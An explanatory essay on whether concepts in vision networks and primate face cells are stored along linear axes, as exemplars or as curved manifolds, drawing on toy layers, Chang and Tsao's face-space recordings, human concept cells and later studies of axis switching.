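# Can the study of single neurons reveal concepts stored along transformation axes in vision networks?

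## Units, directions and transformations in a vision network

A vision network is an artificial neural network that takes an image as input and computes something about it, such as the kind of object it shows or the identity of a face. The network consists of layers of units, and each unit combines outputs of the previous layer into a number called its activation. (In the convolutional networks common in vision, a unit is a channel, which has one activation at every position in the image, so investigators pick a position or take the average.) Training sets the strengths of the connections between units, and nobody decides in advance what any unit should respond to. Interpretability is the study of what these activations represent.

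Much of that research looks for concepts, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as distinct, reusable pieces of information that remain recognisable across contexts, whether or not people have a word for them. The simplest way to look for a concept is to collect the images that most strongly activate a single unit and describe what they have in common. This works well if the concept has its own unit. But a network can also spread a concept over many units, so that it corresponds to a particular combination of activations rather than to any single one. Vision is further complicated because the same object produces a different image from every angle, and the network has to register that the angle has changed, that the object has not, or both.

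### Activations as points in a space

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) uses φ(x) for the activation values of a layer in response to an image x. If the layer has n units, φ(x) is a list of n numbers, called the activation vector, which defines a point in n-dimensional space. Images that produce similar activations lie close together in this space.

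The unit basis is the coordinate system in which each axis is one unit. Let e_i be the list with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. The activation of unit i is then the inner product ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩. Any other list of weights v can take the place of e_i:

⟨φ(x), v⟩ = v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + … + vₙφₙ(x)

This number is the projection of the activation vector onto the direction v. When the squared weights of v add up to one, it measures how far the activation vector extends along v. A single unit corresponds to a direction whose only nonzero weight is on that unit.

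Suppose a layer has two units and the input is one of six photographs, showing face A or face B looking left, straight ahead or right.

| Face | View | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading on v = (0.6, 0.8) | Reading on w = (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | 2 | 11 | 10 | −5 |
| A | front | 6 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| A | right | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| B | left | 5 | 15 | 15 | −5 |
| B | front | 9 | 12 | 15 | 0 |
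| B | right | 13 | 9 | 15 | 5 |

For the top row, the reading on v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 11 = 10 and the reading on w is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 11 = −5. The reading on v depends only on whose face it is, and the reading on w depends only on where the head points. Neither unit separates identity from head direction. The three photographs that activate unit 2 most are B left, B front and A left, so an investigator might reasonably label the unit "face B, or faces looking left". That label fits the photographs, but it matches neither of the two concepts that the layer represents separately along v and w.

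However, the unit basis is special in many layers because they apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. One such function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying ReLU after mixing the units gives a different result from applying it before. Barez and colleagues therefore say that such layers have a privileged basis. They contrast these layers with places where no operation singles out the unit axes, such as the running total to which a transformer's layers add their outputs. A privileged basis makes it possible for training to align concepts with units, but does not guarantee it.

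### Invariance, equivariance and orbits

Let g be a turn of the head by some angle, and gx the image after the turn. A function f of the image is invariant under these turns if, for every g,

f(gx) = f(x).

A perfect recogniser of faces would be invariant in this sense, since it would return the same name from every side. The function is equivariant if

f(gx) = ρ(g) f(x),

where ρ(g) is an operation on the outputs that depends on the turn but not on the image. Invariance is the special case in which ρ(g) changes nothing.

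The toy layer is equivariant. One step to the right adds (4, −3) to the activation vector for both faces and from either starting view, so ρ(g) is the operation "add (4, −3)". Equivariance is informative because the same rule applies to every face. If a turn changed A's activations one way and B's in an unrelated way, the layer would still respond to viewpoint, but we couldn't predict B's change from A's.

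Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, treats turning a head as a transformation of the scene rather than the picture, because a profile contains things that the front view hides. The transformed scene is then rendered and passed through the first layers of the network. Equivariance becomes ψ(τs) ≈ ρ(τ)ψ(s), where s is the scene, τ the transformation, ψ the rendering and the layers together, and ρ(τ) the corresponding operation on the activations. The rule can hold exactly only if any two scenes with the same activation vector still share one after the transformation. Otherwise, no operation on the activations can be right about both.

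An orbit, as used here, is the set of activation vectors produced by applying every degree of one transformation to one input. In the toy layer, A's orbit is the row of points (2, 11), (6, 8), (10, 5), and B's orbit runs parallel to it. Mathematicians primarily use the word for the set of transformed inputs themselves. Marchetti, Tegnér and colleagues (2022) note in *Equivariant Representation Learning via Class-Pose Decomposition* that for rigid objects that move and rotate, an orbit in that sense corresponds to a shape, because it contains every pose of one object and nothing else.

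### Two meanings of "transformation axis"

The phrase "transformation axis" can mean a direction along which activations move as the transformation proceeds, as they move along w when a head turns. It can also mean a direction along which the transformation leaves the value unchanged, like v, where face A stays at 10 from every side. The value along the viewpoint direction w depends only on where a head is pointing, and the value along the identity direction v depends only on whose head it is. It is clearer to reserve "transformation axis" for directions like w and to call directions like v "invariant axes".

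If a transformation adds the same vector d to every activation vector, the projection onto a direction v changes by ⟨d, v⟩, so v is invariant exactly when it is orthogonal to d. The invariant directions form a single line when there are two units and a 511-dimensional space when there are 512. That space includes any direction onto which all faces have the same projection, and such a direction holds no concept. The projection onto an invariant axis for identity must therefore differ between people as well as stay fixed when the viewpoint changes.

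A network may well have both kinds of axis, as the toy layer does. Marchetti and colleagues prove more generally that if every transformation other than doing nothing changes the data, the data can be split without loss into a class part, which the transformation leaves unchanged, and a pose part, on which it acts. They design a representation with these two parts. An ordinary trained network has no such division built in, so we have to measure whether it ends up with both kinds of information and whether either lies along a straight direction.

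### Exemplars, straight axes and curved sets

A layer could store a concept like identity or viewpoint in at least three ways. Two of them come from neuroscience. *Simple and complex cells revisited* (Li and Wang, 2023) presents these two as competing hypotheses about facial identity, and recordings from face cells in monkeys bear directly on the choice between them.

In exemplar coding, a unit responds most to one stored example and less to any stimulus that differs from it. A typical formula for the response is exp(−‖z − p‖²/2σ²), where z is a list of numbers that describes the stimulus, p describes the stored example, and σ sets how quickly the response falls off. The response depends only on the distance between z and p. To store many faces this way, a layer needs many units, each tuned to a different face.

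In axis coding, a unit's response changes linearly with the stimulus's position along one axis. The response is ⟨z, a⟩ + b, where a is the unit's preferred axis and b is a constant. Changes at right angles to a have no effect. Both toy units behave like this. Unit 1 equals 0.6 times the identity value plus 0.8 times the viewpoint value, so raising a face's identity value by 8 and lowering its viewpoint value by 6 leaves the activation unchanged. Images that look nothing alike can therefore produce the same response. No single image produces the largest possible response, at least in the formula, because a stimulus further along the axis always produces a larger one.

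A unit's preferred axis lies in a space of stimulus features and describes only that unit, whereas a direction in activation space combines many units. A network can therefore encode viewpoint along a straight line in activation space even if every unit's preferred axis mixes viewpoint with identity.

The remaining possibility is a concept manifold, a low-dimensional, often curved set of activation vectors that holds the different values of one concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) treats the straight direction as a special case of such a manifold. A layer can tile a manifold with many units that each respond to one small stretch, so the combination of active units indicates the position along the manifold. The learned features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active features out of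 a large set, can tile a manifold in the same way. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) notes that recovering such concepts involves two questions, which concepts are present in an activation and where the activation lies within each of them. The response of a unit on a tiled manifold depends on both, because the unit is inactive if the concept is absent and also if the concept is present with a value outside the unit's stretch.

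### Why a full turn needs more than one coordinate

Some concepts require the curved form. A straight axis can represent a head turning from left profile to right profile, because that range has two ends. But a head that keeps turning returns to where it started. Let c(θ) be the reading along some direction after the head has turned θ degrees. The images at 0° and 360° are identical, so c(0°) = c(360°), and c cannot rise throughout the turn.

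A single reading could instead rise and then fall, but it would then give the same value at different angles. If it changes smoothly, some pair of opposite views must share a reading, because the difference between the readings at θ and θ + 180° has the opposite sign half a turn later and so must pass through zero on the way. Only a jump in the reading can avoid this. *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes such a jump in the plain angle at zero rotation, where it tends to 0 from one side and to a full turn from the other, while the pair (cos θ, sin θ) changes smoothly. The cosine alone is 0.5 at both 60° and 300°, but the sine distinguishes them because it is 0.87 at 60° and −0.87 at 300°.

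Units that tile the range of angles and a pair of coordinates can describe the same activations. Suppose eight units have preferred angles 45° apart, and each responds with 1 + cos(θ − θₖ), where θ is the input's angle and θₖ is the preferred angle of unit k. Rotating the input by 45° shifts each unit's activation to its neighbour. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) treats rotated copies of a unit, such as curve detectors, as equivariant in this sense. Summing the activations with weights cos θₖ gives 4 cos θ, and summing them with weights sin θₖ gives 4 sin θ. As θ varies, the eight activations trace a circle in a plane, so two directions capture them completely, although each unit on its own looks like a detector for one angle. If the units are more narrowly tuned, the loop bends out of the plane and two directions no longer capture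 all of it.

An object's orbit under rotation depends on its symmetry. A hexagonal nut on a table looks the same after a 60° turn, so a full turn traces its orbit six times. A plain round plate looks the same at every angle, so its orbit is a single point.

### A test of recovery

A testable version of the question is whether an investigator who has only each unit's responses can name the concept, read its value and predict the effect of changing it.

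The phrase "only each unit's responses" could describe two practices. An investigator who keeps the full table of activations loses no information, because the reading on any direction is a weighted sum of unit activations. If the six photographs are labelled by face and view, solving for v and w takes only simple algebra. Without the labels it is much harder, because the space contains infinitely many directions and nothing distinguishes the two that matter. An investigator who instead studies the units one at a time and writes a label for each discards the joint pattern that defines a direction. The test evaluates this second practice against the full table.

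To name the concept, an investigator has to identify which property varies, such as viewpoint rather than the direction of the light, and the identification has to remain correct for new images. Reading the concept's value is harder, because the investigator has to say that a head is turned by 20° rather than 40°, for people whose images were not used in the analysis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction, from work on language models, between three claims: that changes in a concept share a subspace, that a linear probe (a weighted sum fitted to labelled examples) can measure the concept, and that adding a fixed vector can change it.

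Predictions can be about changes to the activations as well as changes to the image. In the toy layer, adding (4, −3) to the activations for A's front view gives exactly the activations for A's right view, so any later layer will respond as if the head had turned. Suppose an investigator has labelled unit 1 "faces looking right" and tries to get the same result by raising only that unit, from 6 to 10. The activations become (10, 8). The viewpoint reading reaches only 3.2 instead of 5, and the identity reading rises from 10 to 12.4, nearly halfway to the reading for face B.

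Reading a feature perfectly from a network's activations does not ensure a correct prediction of its value after a transformation. Sun gives a minimal example in which an input has two parts, u and v, the network keeps only u, and the transformation swaps them. u can be read from the activations without error, but its value after the swap is the old v, which the network has discarded.

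## How face cells in monkeys were found to encode axes

Exemplar coding and axis coding make different predictions about how a single cell responds, and the best-known test used cells that respond to faces. In macaque monkeys, the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, contains several small regions called face patches, where most cells respond far more strongly to faces than to other objects. Doris Tsao, one of the neuroscientists who first recorded from these cells, recalls in Scientific American's *How the Brain Reads Faces* that she had expected each cell to respond to specific individuals. Instead, cell after cell responded to faces in general.

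In 2010 Freiwald and Tsao described cells that responded to only a few people, whichever way the head was turned. The cells were in the patch AM (anterior medial), thought to be the last stage of face processing in this part of the brain. A cell like that looks very much like a detector for an individual, so the discovery revived the original idea.

### What the two models predict

Replacing the bell curve and the straight line of the earlier formulas with any suitable function g gives a more general form of the two models:

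exemplar: r = g(‖z − p‖), where g decreases with distance

axis: r = g(⟨z, a⟩)

Here r is the cell's response. As before, z is the face, p is the stored face and a is the preferred axis, which has length one. The average face lies at zero.

The axis and exemplar models predict different responses to changes at right angles to the preferred axis a. A face can be written as z = sa + tu, where u is one such direction, s is the position along a and t is the position along u. An axis cell responds with g(s), whatever t is. An exemplar cell whose stored face lies on the axis at s = m responds according to the distance from that face, √((s − m)² + t²), so for every value of s its response peaks at t = 0 and falls on both sides. With m = 2 and a Gaussian of width 1, moving from t = 0 to t = 2 at s = 1 reduces the exemplar cell's response from 0.61 to 0.08 but leaves the axis cell's response unchanged.

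Measurements along the preferred axis alone can't distinguish an axis cell from an exemplar cell, because an exemplar cell's response also rises as s approaches m. The two are even harder to tell apart when the exemplar cell's stored face is far outside the range of ordinary faces. If the stored face is 2 steps from the average face, moving one step sideways from the average increases the distance to the stored face by 12%. If it is 20 steps away, the same step increases the distance by about 0.1%, which makes the exemplar cell practically indistinguishable from an axis cell. A fair comparison therefore has to limit how extreme a stored face can be.

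### A face space with 50 dimensions

To run the comparison, Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, needed a space in which every point was a realistic face. They started with frontal photographs of 200 people and marked 58 landmarks on each, such as points on the outline of the face, the eyes and the mouth. The positions of the landmarks describe the shape of a face. Chang and Tsao then warped every photograph so that its landmarks matched the average positions. The warped photographs still differ in appearance, such as skin tone and the brightness of the eyes.

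Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of examples varies most, reduced the descriptions of shape and appearance to 25 dimensions each, forming a 50-dimensional space. Most of these dimensions change several parts of the face together. The first shape dimension, for example, alters the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes.

Chang and Tsao drew 2,000 random faces from this space and showed each one to two macaques three to five times, for 150 milliseconds each time. They recorded 205 cells one at a time, 106 in the middle face patches (ML and MF) and 99 in AM. They kept only cells that responded to faces at least about twice as strongly as to other objects.

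### Estimating the preferred axis

For each cell, they calculated the average of all the faces, weighted by the number of spikes each face evoked:

â = Σ rₙzₙ / Σ rₙ

This spike-triggered average recovers the preferred axis of a true axis cell, whose response is ⟨z, a⟩ + b, if the features average zero, are uncorrelated and vary equally. The constant b then drops out of the numerator because bz averages to zero, and what remains is proportional to a. Chang and Tsao removed the correlations between dimensions, but the dimensions still varied by different amounts, which tilts the estimate towards the more variable ones. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, a later paper, instead takes the fitted coefficients of the linear equation as the preferred axis. For an exemplar cell, the spike-triggered average points roughly towards the stored face, so using it does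 not presuppose axis coding.

The average cell was tuned to about six of the 50 dimensions, and responses rose steadily from one end of the preferred axis to the other. Most cells in the middle patches, ML and MF, depended more on shape, while most cells in AM depended more on appearance. This fits the earlier finding that cells in the middle patches prefer particular views while AM cells tolerate changes of view. A modest turn of the head moves the landmarks, and so mostly changes shape, whereas a change of person also changes appearance.

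### The test at right angles

A steady rise in response along the preferred axis is compatible with both models, so Chang and Tsao distinguished them by measuring responses at right angles to that axis. For each AM cell, they generated 2,000 random directions orthogonal to the preferred axis, kept the 300 along which the faces varied most, and averaged the cell's response curves along them. They used only the appearance dimensions because AM cells are fairly insensitive to shape, and including the shape dimensions could have flattened the curves for that reason alone.

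The real cells' curves were almost flat. To find out what curves exemplar cells would have produced, the researchers simulated a counterpart for each real cell. The counterpart's response fell with distance from one of the 200 original faces, and it matched the real cell in noise and in how few faces it responded to. In a second set of simulated cells, each cell stored 81 pictures of one person, in nine views at each of nine positions, and responded according to the closest match. Both simulated sets gave clear bell-shaped curves.

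The real cells were flatter than simulated exemplar cells that counted differences along the preferred axis eight times as much as sideways differences, a weighting that can make an exemplar cell look flat. The recordings also did not match simulated cells that stored extreme faces, twice as far from the average as a typical real face.

Chang and Tsao then tested the prediction. While still recording from a cell, they calculated its preferred axis and generated 144 new faces on a grid, with one side along that axis and the other at right angles to it. Across 22 cells, the response varied only 8.5% as much at right angles to the preferred axis as along it. Faces that looked very different produced nearly identical responses. Chang and Tsao call such faces metamers, a term from colour science for physically different lights that look the same. In a 50-dimensional space, two faces can differ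 in 49 independent directions and still be metamers for an axis cell.

They also fitted both models to the responses of 32 cells, using 1,900 faces for the fit and 100 others for the test. Both models included a flexible curve applied to the output, and the exemplar model's stored faces could be no further from the origin of the face space than twice the average distance of real faces. The axis model explained 57% of the variance in the responses, and the exemplar model explained 42%. Responses to repeated presentations of the same faces predicted each other at about 71%, so the axis model explained around four-fifths of the variance that any model could.

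Whether a cell encodes an axis depends on the feature space used to describe the faces. When Chang and Tsao replaced their space with one computed from the raw pixels, without first aligning the landmarks, an axis model explained only about 30% of the variance. A poor fit may therefore reflect badly chosen features, since a cell can respond linearly to one set of features and look complicated when described with another.

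Graded responses of this kind also occur for images other than faces. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* analyzes recordings from V4, an earlier visual area. It defines an axis for each cell between the natural images that activate the cell most and least, and reports approximately linear responses along that axis.

### Reading faces from 205 cells

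If every cell computes a weighted sum of features, the population's responses are given by R = SF + C, where R is the list of responses, S contains the cells' weights, F is the list of 50 feature values, and C contains the cells' constants. Solving for F recovers the face. Chang and Tsao estimated the solution by linear regression on 1,999 faces, applied it to the remaining face, and repeated this for every face in the set.

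The reconstructions closely resembled the faces the monkeys had seen. Choosing the face closest to the reconstruction from a set of 40 identified the right one about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. Human volunteers matched a reconstruction to the right face 88% of the time when the alternative was a random face, and 70% when it was the most similar of 39 others. In Scientific American's *How We Save Face*, Tsao said the result "speaks to how compact and efficient this feature-based neural code is".

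The reconstructions are weaker evidence for axis coding than the flat curves, although they got most of the publicity. Chang and Tsao simulated 2,000 exemplar cells and computed the main components of the population's activity. The first 40 components were almost perfectly linear in the facial features, although no individual cell was. This indicates that a linear method could also recover a good deal about a face from a large population of exemplar cells.

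When a small network received input from only ten simulated cells, it identified faces more accurately from axis responses than from exemplar responses if the face space had more than three dimensions. With 200 cells and little noise, exemplar responses worked better in low-dimensional spaces, and the two worked about equally well above six dimensions. The argument that axis coding is efficient therefore depends on faces varying in many ways at once.

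Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *Commentary: The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, object that the study argues against a straw man, the idea of one cell per face. They point to recordings from 1992 in which two axes already explained most of the variation in how cells in this region responded to faces. They also ask what result would have counted as a failure, and whether a space built from pictures of round fruit would have done just as well. The complaint about a missing comparison has force against the reconstructions but less against the flat curves, because the same analysis did not produce flat curves for simulated exemplar cells.

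Their more basic objection is that decoding a face from a group of cells does not show that the animal uses those cells to recognise faces. In an earlier experiment, damage to the superior temporal sulcus, where much of the monkey's face network lies, only slightly affected the recognition of individual faces. Rossion and Taubert also doubt that monkeys recognise human faces the way people do. The description of the cells' tuning still stands, but these objections limit what we can conclude from it about recognition.

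### One axis for two views

An axis that encodes identity should still do so when the head turns. Chang and Tsao built a matching space of profile faces, in which the same 50 numbers described the same person from the side, and recorded 46 AM cells while showing frontal and profile faces. For the appearance dimensions, the preferred axis estimated from profiles was highly correlated with the one estimated from frontal views. The correlation was stronger in cells that depended mainly on appearance than in cells that depended on shape.

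They then fitted a single linear model, with the same weights for both views, and could identify faces from either view well above chance. In network terms, many AM cells have something close to an invariant axis, because their responses vary with appearance but change little with viewpoint. The evidence covers only frontal and full-profile views, and a cell could in principle respond differently at the angles between them.

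### Why an axis cell can look like a detector for one person

Axis coding could also explain the selective AM cells that Freiwald and Tsao had described. An axis cell can respond to very few faces if g stays near zero over most of the axis and rises steeply at the end. Suppose that positions along the axis follow a normal distribution and the cell fires only for faces more than two standard deviations above the average. The cell would then respond to about 2.3% of faces, or about one person in a test with photographs of 50 people. The experimenter might reasonably conclude that the cell is specific to that person. If the cell's axis is also stable across views, the cell will respond to the same person in profile.

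The mistake becomes clear with a larger set of faces. Among 2,000 random faces, the same cell would respond to about 46, which all have a high value on one axis but can differ in every other respect. Chang and Tsao observed this pattern in their most selective cells, whose responses were strongly nonlinear along the preferred axis and almost flat at right angles to it. Several of these cells had seemed puzzling because they responded to a handful of faces that didn't obviously resemble one another. Those faces differed greatly, but in directions that barely affected the cell's response.

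Chang and Tsao conclude that the face patches contain no detectors for specific individuals. They add that such detectors would be easy to build by combining many axis cells and letting the strongest match suppress the others. They suggest that the brain measures faces in the face patches and identifies them elsewhere.

### Concept cells in the human brain

The strongest evidence for cells that respond to individuals comes from the human medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) describes a study of eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The researchers first showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. In a later session,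 they showed three to eight different versions of every picture that had produced a response.

The researchers made 993 recordings, 343 from single cells and the rest from small clusters of cells that they could not separate. In 132 of the recordings, the cells responded to at least one picture, and on average to fewer than 3% of the pictures. In 51 of those, the response generalised across different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. One cell in the hippocampus responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and to none of the other 80 pictures, which included some of her with Brad Pitt. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name.

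Eight recordings showed selective responses to both a person or object and the corresponding name. Neuroscientists now call cells that respond this way concept cells. A recent study with a much larger sample, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, found that 86 of 314 selective neurons responded to both a picture and the written name of what it showed.

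One cluster in the 2005 recordings responded to pictures of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House, so the response followed what the patient thought the pictures showed.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues do not propose that there is one cell for each person. Eight of the 51 recordings showed responses to two different individuals or objects, and a half-hour session can test only a tiny fraction of the things a cell might respond to. They also argue that if every cell responded to just one thing in the world, the chance of finding that thing among some 90 pictures would be very small, so finding so many responsive cells suggests that each cell represents more than one thing.

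Concept cells do not fit the exemplar equation particularly well either. Cao (2025) describes the exemplar-based model as one in which highly selective but visually invariant neurons represent faces. That description is broader than the equation, in which a cell's response falls with distance in a space of visual features. The words "Halle Berry" are far from a photograph of her in any such space, and they have no position in a space of faces. Concept cells are thus good evidence that the brain has cells tied to particular people, but not that those cells respond based on visual similarity to a stored face.

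These cells are also in a different part of the brain from the face patches, so both findings can be right. Quian Quiroga wrote a commentary, *How Do We Recognize a Face?*, which Cell published in the same issue as Chang and Tsao's paper. He returned to the contrast as a co-author of *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (Rey, Gori and colleagues, 2020), which compares the graded responses of inferotemporal cells with the behaviour of cells in and around the hippocampus. Rey and colleagues argue that medial temporal cells mostly lack information about sensory features, which suits their role in memory, and that a full memory combines the activity of these cells with the features represented in the neocortex.

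### What brain scans can decide

Researchers can record from single cells in people only in unusual medical circumstances, so most human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood flow in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains a very large number of cells. Carlin and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses*, used fMRI to compare the two kinds of tuning.

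Ten volunteers watched animations of 12 computer-generated faces, each turning to the left or to the right. The faces lay in four directions from the average face, at three distances. In one model, each of 1,000 simulated cells had a random preferred direction and a response that rose along it in an S-shaped ramp:

r = 1 / (1 + exp((o − x)/k))

Here x is the position along the preferred direction, o shifts the ramp and k sets how gradual it is. In the exemplar model, each simulated cell had a Gaussian response around a preferred face, and most preferred faces were close to the average. A third model, not specific to faces, consisted of Gabor filters, which respond to local stripes of a given orientation and width.

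Carlin and Kriegeskorte compared the distances between the activity patterns for every pair of faces. In the fusiform face area, a human region that responds strongly to faces, the ramp, Gabor and exemplar models all predicted these distances about equally well. The region's average activity increased as faces became more distinctive. The ramp and Gabor models predicted this increase, but the exemplar model predicted a decrease because few of its cells responded most strongly to distinctive faces. A variant of the exemplar model with more of these cells matched the distances considerably worse.

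The scans therefore count against one population of exemplar cells. They do not rule out exemplar tuning in general, since a different arrangement of preferred faces might fit both measurements. They also do not establish ramp tuning, because a model with no face dimensions did just as well.

Distances between patterns reveal little about single cells, because rotating the coordinate system of a population changes what every cell responds to but leaves every distance the same. In the toy layer with two units, face A looking left produces the activations (2, 11) and face B looking right produces (13, 9), so the squared distance between them is 11² + 2² = 125. In a layer with one unit for identity and one for viewpoint, the same two images could produce (10, −5) and (15, 5), and the squared distance would again be 5² + 10² = 125. An investigator with only the distances could not tell whether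 the units mix the two concepts or separate them.

Averaging within a voxel can also produce tuning that none of its cells has. Suppose one cell responds with max(0, x) and another with max(0, −x). Their sum is |x|, which increases with distance from the average in either direction. The voxel appears to encode distinctiveness, although both cells encode a direction. Carlin and Kriegeskorte found that including this averaging in the ramp and Gabor models improved their fit to the fusiform data. Averaging also made the Gabor model's responses tolerant of mirror-image views, so some apparent invariance in scans may come from the measurement.

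Population data can show that a brain region carries information about faces, and can rule out a model whose overall predictions fail, but finding out what one cell is tuned to requires recording from it. For example, *Single neuron responses underlying face recognition in the human midfusiform face-selective cortex* reports that individual cells responded about as strongly to places as to faces, but that significantly more cells responded to faces. A scan would show the region responding more strongly to faces, and it would be natural but wrong to infer that its individual cells do too.

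### Whether a cell's axis has a meaning

If a cell's response doesn't change as faces vary at right angles to an axis, the cell has a single preferred axis, but that axis may not correspond to anything a person would name. Cells were tuned to an average of six dimensions in Chang and Tsao's space. This might mean that the cells' axes don't match nameable features, or it might reflect the choice of dimensions, which came from a statistical procedure and could line up with the cells less well than another set would.

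In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (2021), Higgins, Chang and colleagues looked for such dimensions with an artificial network called a β-VAE. The network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and rebuilds the image from them. During training, a penalty of strength β pushes the latent variables to vary independently. This often yields variables that each control one recognisable property, which is called disentanglement. The network learned from unlabelled face images, without any brain data.

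Higgins and colleagues compared the latent variables with recordings of 159 AM cells in monkeys viewing 2,100 natural faces. They predicted each cell's response from all the latent variables and checked whether the prediction depended mostly on one of them. By this measure, the β-VAE matched single cells better than every alternative they tried, including the space of shape and appearance, principal components and a deep face-recognition network. It did about as well as equally small samples of the real cells matched against the full set. Across 400 trained networks, those that separated their latent variables better also matched individual cells more closely, with a correlation of 0.96.

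The match fell sharply when Higgins and colleagues replaced the real cells with artificial ones made by mixing the recordings. This suggests that the individual cell matters, but the evidence is limited because the mixing weights were random and all positive. Each artificial cell was therefore a broad average of the population, and averaging like this would weaken almost any one-to-one match. The comparison with other models is more persuasive, because principal components and the shape-and-appearance dimensions are also reasonable coordinates for the same faces, yet they matched single cells less well.

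The meanings given to the latent variables are less certain than the match between those variables and the cells. Higgins and colleagues asked 300 people to choose a description for each of 11 latent variables from 17 options. On average, 32% chose the most popular description, compared with about 12% expected by chance, and the figure ranged from 11% to 71%. One cell's response followed a variable that looked like gender and another's followed the presence of a smile, but some variables had no agreed meaning. Only about a tenth of the cells had a single latent variable that explained more than half as much of their response as all 50 shape and appearance dimensions combined.

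Higgins and colleagues reconstructed faces that the network had never seen using just 12 cells, each of which predicted one latent variable. They needed 27 and 30 cells with two similar networks that lacked the same pressure to disentangle. In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, Soulos and Isik (2024) found that disentangled variables also predict human fMRI responses well, though fMRI voxels can't show whether single human cells line up with those variables.

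All the faces in the monkey experiment were frontal, evenly lit and without strong expressions. An axis measured under those conditions may not describe the same cell under other conditions. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* found that face cells' axes for faces were uncorrelated with their axes for other objects.

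## Where one fixed axis per cell is not enough

If a cell encodes one fixed axis, experimenters should find the same axis with any sufficiently varied set of images. Face cells allow a strict test because they also respond, more weakly, to things that aren't faces. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026), Yuelin Shi, Doris Tsao and colleagues estimated two axes for each cell, one from its responses to faces and one from its responses to other objects.

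### Separate axes for faces and objects

Shi and colleagues showed macaques 1,525 photographs of human faces and 1,392 of other objects, each for 150 milliseconds, and recorded with probes that pick up many cells at once. They found 310 cells in the face patch ML and 153 in AM that responded to the images. The axis analyses used only face-selective cells for which both axes predicted responses to new images with some success, which left 151 cells in ML and 76 in AM.

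To describe faces and objects in the same coordinates, the researchers passed the images through AlexNet, an early image-classification network, and recorded the activations of a late layer, fc6. They then used principal component analysis to reduce the layer's 4,096 activations to 60 dimensions. In a plot of the first two dimensions, faces occupy one corner.

The object axes of different cells consistently pointed towards that corner, with a standard deviation of 37° in their angles, so an object evoked a stronger response if its features resembled those of a face. The directions of the same cells' face axes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 82°. A cell's axis for one category explained none of the variance in its responses to the other. In one cell the two axes pointed in opposite directions, even though the object axis explained 62% of the variance in its responses to objects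 and the face axis explained 54% for faces.

A result like this could come from an unmeasured feature. Suppose a cell responds only to feature 2, but the experimenter has measured only feature 1. If the two features are positively correlated across objects and negatively correlated across faces, the fitted axis will point in opposite directions for objects and faces, even though the cell's tuning is the same for both. This concern is realistic because the 60 dimensions captured 81% of the variance in the fc6 activations for objects but only 62% for faces.

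Shi and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on the 126 most face-selective units in fc6 itself. These units have a single axis in the feature space because the space is built from their own layer, and the missing dimensions affect them too. Their face and object axes were correlated, unlike those of the cells, so incomplete features alone do not explain the difference between a cell's two axes.

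The control does not rule out fixed nonlinear tuning, because the AlexNet units are linear in this space and a cell may not be. For example, an exemplar cell's response could peak at 3 on a dimension where objects range from 0 to 2 and faces from 4 to 5. The response would then rise along the dimension for objects and fall for faces, so the two fitted axes would be opposite even though the cell's tuning never changed. To exclude this explanation, we need to know how the axes develop over time.

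### A reversal at about 100 milliseconds

Shi and colleagues refitted both axes in successive 20-millisecond windows. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, a cell's face axis resembled its object axis, so the more face-like of two faces evoked the stronger response. After about 100 milliseconds, the correlation between the two axes became negative. The object axis had settled by 60 milliseconds and did not change afterward. In the first two dimensions, 62% of ML cells and 57% of AM cells clearly reversed their tuning to faces. The reversal took less than 20 milliseconds and happened at about the same time across the population. No fixed function of the image, linear or nonlinear, can produce this reversal, because the same faces evoked opposite patterns of response in the same cell a few hundredths of a second apart.

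Shi and colleagues interpret the reversal as a switch from detecting faces to telling them apart. Early on, most cells respond to what faces have in common, which helps with detecting a face but not much with identifying it. Later, the cells also become tuned to finer differences. One cell, for example, acquired tuning to a combination of the distance between the eyes, chin shape and complexion. The population's responses also became more varied. Explaining 90% of their variance took 91 dimensions at 120–140 milliseconds, up from 79 at 80–100 milliseconds.

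Because of this switch, a linear decoder trained on early responses failed completely to reconstruct faces from late responses, and one trained on late responses failed on early ones. When each decoder was tested on the same time window it was trained on, early responses gave better reconstructions with a small number of cells, and late responses did with a large number. This makes sense if the early code concentrates on a few dimensions along which faces vary a lot, while the late code spreads over many.

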